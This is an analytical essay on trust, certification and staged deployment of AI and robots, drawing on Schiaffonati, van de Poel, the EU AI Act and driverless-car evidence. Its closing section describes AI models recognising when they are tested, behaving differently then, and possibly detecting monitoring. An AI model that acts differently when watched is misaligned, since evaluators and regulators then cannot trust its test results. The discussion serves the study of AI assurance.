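There is still some reason to keep the vocabulary of trust. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that accounts that restrict trust to agents also limit our ability to distrust anything else. For example, a patient with dark skin might reasonably want to say she distrusts the skin-cancer program.

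### An explanation or a list?

A sceptic could say that Zanotti and colleagues have taken the Commission's requirements and renamed them "trust". They give no complete list of what makes AI trustworthy, and they leave open whether philosophers should look for one. But an explanation of trust should make clear why some requirements belong on the list and others do not. The guidelines include environmental wellbeing, for example. If a hospital ran the skin-cancer program on highly polluting electricity, a patient would have reason to object, but hardly any reason to distrust the diagnosis. The idea of protecting vulnerable people could help to decide which requirements belong, but Zanotti and colleagues do not use it for this.

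Kelp and Simion (2025) offer a more unified account, on which being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks their account elegantly explains cancer-diagnosis systems by appealing to the function these systems acquire, but doubts that it extends easily to other kinds of AI. Their account would suit Schiaffonati's view of robots as technical artefacts, which people judge by their function. If the program's function is to find skin cancer in any patient, doing badly on dark skin makes it less trustworthy, and the account doesn't need a separate fairness requirement. But the program's function does not determine who is responsible for its mistakes.

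Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, instead defines trust without ethics, as a measure of how efficiently people rely on a system. Other things being equal, doctors trust a system more if they check it less or have more confidence in it. Ethical considerations can still help describe how and why people trust AI. This definition gives researchers something to measure, but it counts checking against trust. Zanotti and colleagues want people to keep assessing opaque systems in use, and on their account a system can deserve both trust and constant checking. That seems the better result for a robot that keeps entering unfamiliar buildings.

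They have more trouble saying what exactly is trustworthy. They treat trustworthiness as a property of the trusted party, but the guidelines require human oversight and accountability, which depend on how an organisation uses a system. Two hospitals could run identical copies of the skin-cancer program. In one, a dermatologist reviews every diagnosis and everyone knows who is responsible for mistakes, while the other has no such arrangements. The program's test results are the same in both, but only the first hospital meets these requirements.

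Zanotti and colleagues could reply that the "system" includes the people around the software. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, where they attribute trustworthiness to a network in which people still play a fundamental role, rather than to the artefact alone. This reply would answer much of Ryan's worry about responsibility, because the people who can bear responsibility are part of what we trust. It would also mean that no test of the software alone, however thorough, could show that the system is trustworthy.

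## What do her arguments imply for certification and AI assurance?

If testing the software alone cannot show that a system is trustworthy, it is unclear what a certificate for that system could mean. Schiaffonati has not addressed this directly. She does not mention certification in her 2022 article, in her essay *Explorative Experiments and Digital Humanism*, or in *AI-Related Risk* (Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti, 2026), the slides for a talk she gave in Vienna that May. In the essay, she leaves open how people can best adopt explorative experiments in practice. The conclusions about certificates below are therefore inferences from her work.

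Certifiers generally grant a certificate when a system conforms to one or more standards, as Winfield and Studley explain in *On the relationship between benchmarking, standards and certification in robotics and AI*. A standard has to specify in advance what to check, which is hard when designers do not know which features of the environment matter. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* describes a similar difficulty with risk assessment, which begins by defining an application's purpose and limits. But AI often operates in environments whose boundaries nobody can completely define.

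One could infer that a certificate should list the conditions in which testers tried the system. No set of trials could show that a system is "safe for searching buildings", but a certificate could state that it "completed 300 runs in single-storey offices with dry floors and no smoke". A rescue team outside a burning warehouse would then know that the certificate did not cover its case. Such a certificate can still mislead, because testers will list only the conditions they thought to record.

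Another inference is that approval should come in stages, with monitoring, and that regulators should be able to revoke it. If some of the evidence becomes available only once a system is in use, a single decision before release is made too early.

### Why introduce a technology in small steps?

Schiaffonati takes her case for incremental introduction largely from van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know what its social effects will be. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change.

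One response is to anticipate the effects better. Schiaffonati mentions cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and a large effort by the engineering association IEEE to identify ethical problems at the design stage. She thinks these methods are not always enough when there is little operating experience, though she does not object to them. Van de Poel adds that anticipation can direct attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming all the matter on the planet.

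Schiaffonati objects that a precautionary halt would stop any technology whose effects are uncertain and prevent people from gaining the experience that could reduce the uncertainty. She therefore prefers small, monitored steps.

Introducing a technology in small steps works best when harm appears quickly and stays small. It works less well when harm is slow to appear. Van de Poel notes that more than fifty years of nuclear power provide very little experience of storing waste for up to 10,000 years. A software update can also be too large a step if a company installs it on every robot in its fleet overnight, even if it changes only a few lines of code.

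### Sixteen conditions for a responsible experiment

Van de Poel treats the introduction of an experimental technology as an experiment on society, and derives sixteen conditions for it from four principles of medical ethics:

- To avoid harm, experimenters should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits. They should monitor the experiment while protecting privacy, be able and willing to change or stop it, contain risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, avoid getting locked into one technology and avoid undermining people's resilience.
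- To do good, they should have reason to expect social benefits and make clear who is responsible for each part of the experiment.
- To respect autonomy, they should inform the subjects, get approval from a democratically legitimate body, give subjects influence over the experiment and let them withdraw.
- For the sake of justice, they should protect vulnerable people, leave them out or make sure that they particularly benefit. They should also distribute hazards and benefits fairly, and make any harm reversible or compensate for it.

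Schiaffonati applies all sixteen conditions to rescue robots. One is that a team must exhaust other means of learning, so it would first test its robot in laboratories and other controlled settings. This condition becomes more demanding as prediction improves, because a team that can simulate a hundred floor plans has less justification for learning the same things among real victims.

She suggests scaling up gradually, from small buildings without victims to larger ones with victims, under varied conditions. She does not specify what would justify each move. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, fifty runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent. The first building with victims also differs from the earlier ones in more than size, since an injured person may grab the robot or lie in its path.

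She proposes a large red button to provide the ability to stop. This helps when somebody can see the danger and reach the robot, by hand or by radio. But a robot that stops in a doorway may block the only way out, and stopping a robot while it is carrying somebody does not make that person safe. Van de Poel's condition is also broader, because it concerns stopping the whole experiment. For certification, somebody must therefore be able and willing to withdraw every robot of the same type.

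Informing the subjects is the hardest of the four. Schiaffonati accepts that informed consent is impossible in an emergency, and suggests fitting robots with lights and sounds so that victims notice them. A trapped person could then tell that a robot is coming, but not what it might do wrong.

### People who cannot consent

One objection is that field trials use people as test subjects without their permission, and that people in a collapsed building are the least able to refuse. Van de Poel does not require individual consent for new technologies in general, because it may be impossible to identify everyone affected, any one of them could block a technology however much it would benefit society, and nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown. He relies instead on collective approval, and the other conditions are meant to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people.

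Schiaffonati offers several partial answers. A democratically legitimate body could approve the trials, former victims could help plan them, and a conscious victim could refuse to be carried by a robot. Anyone the robot harmed could receive compensation, perhaps through something like insurance. She admits that victims are especially vulnerable and also the people the robots are meant to help.

None of this amounts to consent from an unconscious person, but medicine faces the same problem. Since 1996, American rules have allowed some emergency trials without consent if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, patients stand to benefit directly and researchers consult the community beforehand. A rescue trial could meet a similar standard if the robots searched in addition to the usual human team, but it would be much harder to defend if the team had to wait outside while the robots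 searched.

Bystanders are in a worse position. A victim may benefit from the robot's presence, but a pedestrian who never uses driverless taxis still shares the street with them and cannot realistically withdraw.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Staged approval requires a way to decide how cautious each stage should be. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) borrow a finer division from research on natural disasters. The hazard is the source of harm, such as an earthquake. Exposure is the people and property it could reach. Vulnerability is how easily it would damage them, which depends, for example, on building standards and evacuation plans.

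Different AI systems can be risky for different reasons. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of software that manages road traffic, where a failure could kill people. A recommender system on a large social network may do little harm to each user, but it reaches a great many. A care robot may be risky mainly because its users are frail. Distinguishing these reasons also suggests remedies. Someone who cannot make a robot fail less often can keep people out of its way or train them to deal with its failures.

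In the Vienna slides, Schiaffonati and colleagues point out that the draft AI Act did not list recommender systems as high-risk until the June 2023 amendments, and they explain the addition by exposure. But lawmakers dropped the addition from the final Act, so the example better illustrates what the law leaves out.

The 2024 paper recommends this analysis particularly for general-purpose AI. But the open-ended uses of such systems make all three components hard to estimate, as Zanotti and colleagues recognise in their other paper on risk. Dividing risk into components seems more helpful for choosing precautions than for calculating the risk. For example, a developer can limit exposure by releasing a model to a thousand people first, even without knowing what they will do with it.

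### Why approving the parts does not approve the whole

The Vienna talk adds that risks interact. Schiaffonati and colleagues distinguish three cases: one hazard can directly cause another, make it more likely, or change how much damage it does. Their main example is an insulin pump controlled by a glucose monitor that has learned one patient's patterns. The patient then develops a second illness, still without clear symptoms, that changes how their glucose behaves. The monitor misreads the new pattern and the pump gives the wrong dose, which speeds up the complications of diabetes. A patient who relies on the device and no longer checks it is more vulnerable to all of this.

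Some invented figures show why this matters for certification. Suppose the monitor would cause a wrong dose 1 per cent of the time, but an attentive patient catches nine in ten of these errors. The patient then gets a wrong dose 0.1 per cent of the time. Now suppose the manufacturer halves the monitor's error rate to 0.5 per cent, and the patient, impressed by the improvement, catches only two errors in ten. The patient now gets a wrong dose 0.4 per cent of the time, four times as often as before, even though the monitor itself has improved.

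The change would have passed a test of the monitor alone. Certifiers would have to study the patient and the device together, long enough for habits to form. They would also need to know who notices when the patient's health changes, since in the original example nobody has altered the device.

Schiaffonati and colleagues apply the same reasoning to driverless cars. The danger may come from the software, a pedestrian's behaviour, a gap in regulation or the way many vehicles interact. Goals such as safety and privacy can also conflict, because vehicles that collect more data about their surroundings may drive more safely but intrude more on privacy. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* that an ethical analysis of a robot must cover more than its software. Certifiers cannot test every interaction in a city, but they can avoid treating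 approval of a car's vision system as approval of the whole taxi service.

### How current assurance practice compares

Engineers in several safety-critical industries already use safety cases, which are close to what her arguments call for. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the rescue robot, the main claim might be that it can search single-storey offices without injuring anyone. Supporting claims would cover its braking, its behaviour when the radio fails and the training of its operators, each with its own tests. This format suits van de Poel's conditions, which he intends as a framework for argument, not a checklist. Explorative trials can supply evidence about the robot's limits, but they cannot support a claim that the team has found every hazard.

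A safety case also goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes plans for a project to address this in robots that adapt themselves, but reports no results. The robot would check each proposed change by simulation or experiment before making it. A separate checker would then monitor whether the assumptions behind the approval still held. In one example, a ship has to steer a zigzag course to learn how it now handles, and it may do so only with enough clear water around it.

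The AI Act contains parts of the same approach. Providers must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, though they carry it out themselves for most of the stand-alone uses on the high-risk list. Systems that meet European standards are meant to receive a presumption of conformity, as Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024) note in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*. But *AI Assessment in Practice*, which presents a certification scheme based on 38 standards, laws and other documents, reports that regulations and technical standards do not clearly specify which methods and metrics to use. Most AI risk standards also predate today's general-purpose systems, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

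The Act also provides for learning about systems before and after release. Developers can try systems in a "sandbox" under a regulator's supervision. If the authorities approve the plan, they can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months with one possible extension. Subjects must generally give informed consent and be able to withdraw, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A trial on unconscious disaster victims would be very unlikely to meet these conditions. After release, providers must keep monitoring performance and report serious incidents, and authorities can order a system off the market.

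This is closer to staged approval than the phrase "conformity assessment" suggests. But a provider can go from assessment to unlimited sale in one step, since the Act does not generally require a small release first. A substantial modification to the system triggers a new assessment, but a change in the patient or the building does not. *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* criticises the Act's annexes for ignoring the scale of the connected systems, such as transport networks, in which AI will operate. The Act does regulate use as well as the product, since it gives organisations that use high-risk AI duties that include human oversight.

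The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties, and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates in force can be found in the current consolidated text.

### What driverless cars have shown

The AI Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle-approval law, but driverless cars are the best test of incremental introduction so far. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars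 driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years.

Companies therefore could not prove this by road testing before release, and regulators let the cars onto the roads in stages. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries or worse. Waymo funded the study and employed its authors.

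This is strong evidence about injuries, despite the conflict of interest, because the differences are so large. It is weak evidence about deaths, since at the rate RAND used, human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. The results also combine successive versions of the software and leave out motorways, so a certificate based on them should name the cities and the type of road.

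Gradual deployment has also revealed failures that earlier testing missed. In 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 1,200 vehicles because the vehicles could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. These barriers are a real counterpart to Schiaffonati's round obstacles. The company could correct the whole fleet with an update.

Its rival Cruise did worse. In October 2023, about two months after California regulators allowed the company to expand its paid service in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. Revocable approval worked in that the cars left the road. But Cruise had not properly disclosed the dragging to regulators, and it later admitted to submitting a false report. Monitoring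 that depends on the company's own account is therefore not enough, and a permit should give regulators direct access to the recordings.

### Systems that can recognise a test

Incremental introduction relies on a system behaving the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. Volkswagen deliberately violated this condition with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. AI models can do something similar without being programmed to. In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

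Schiaffonati's robots fail in new buildings because the buildings differ from the laboratory, and a more realistic test helps. If a model can recognise tests, evaluators also have to find out whether it behaved well because it detected one, a problem her robot cases do not include. Monitoring in real use can help, as road measurements did with Volkswagen, but a model may also be able to detect the monitoring.
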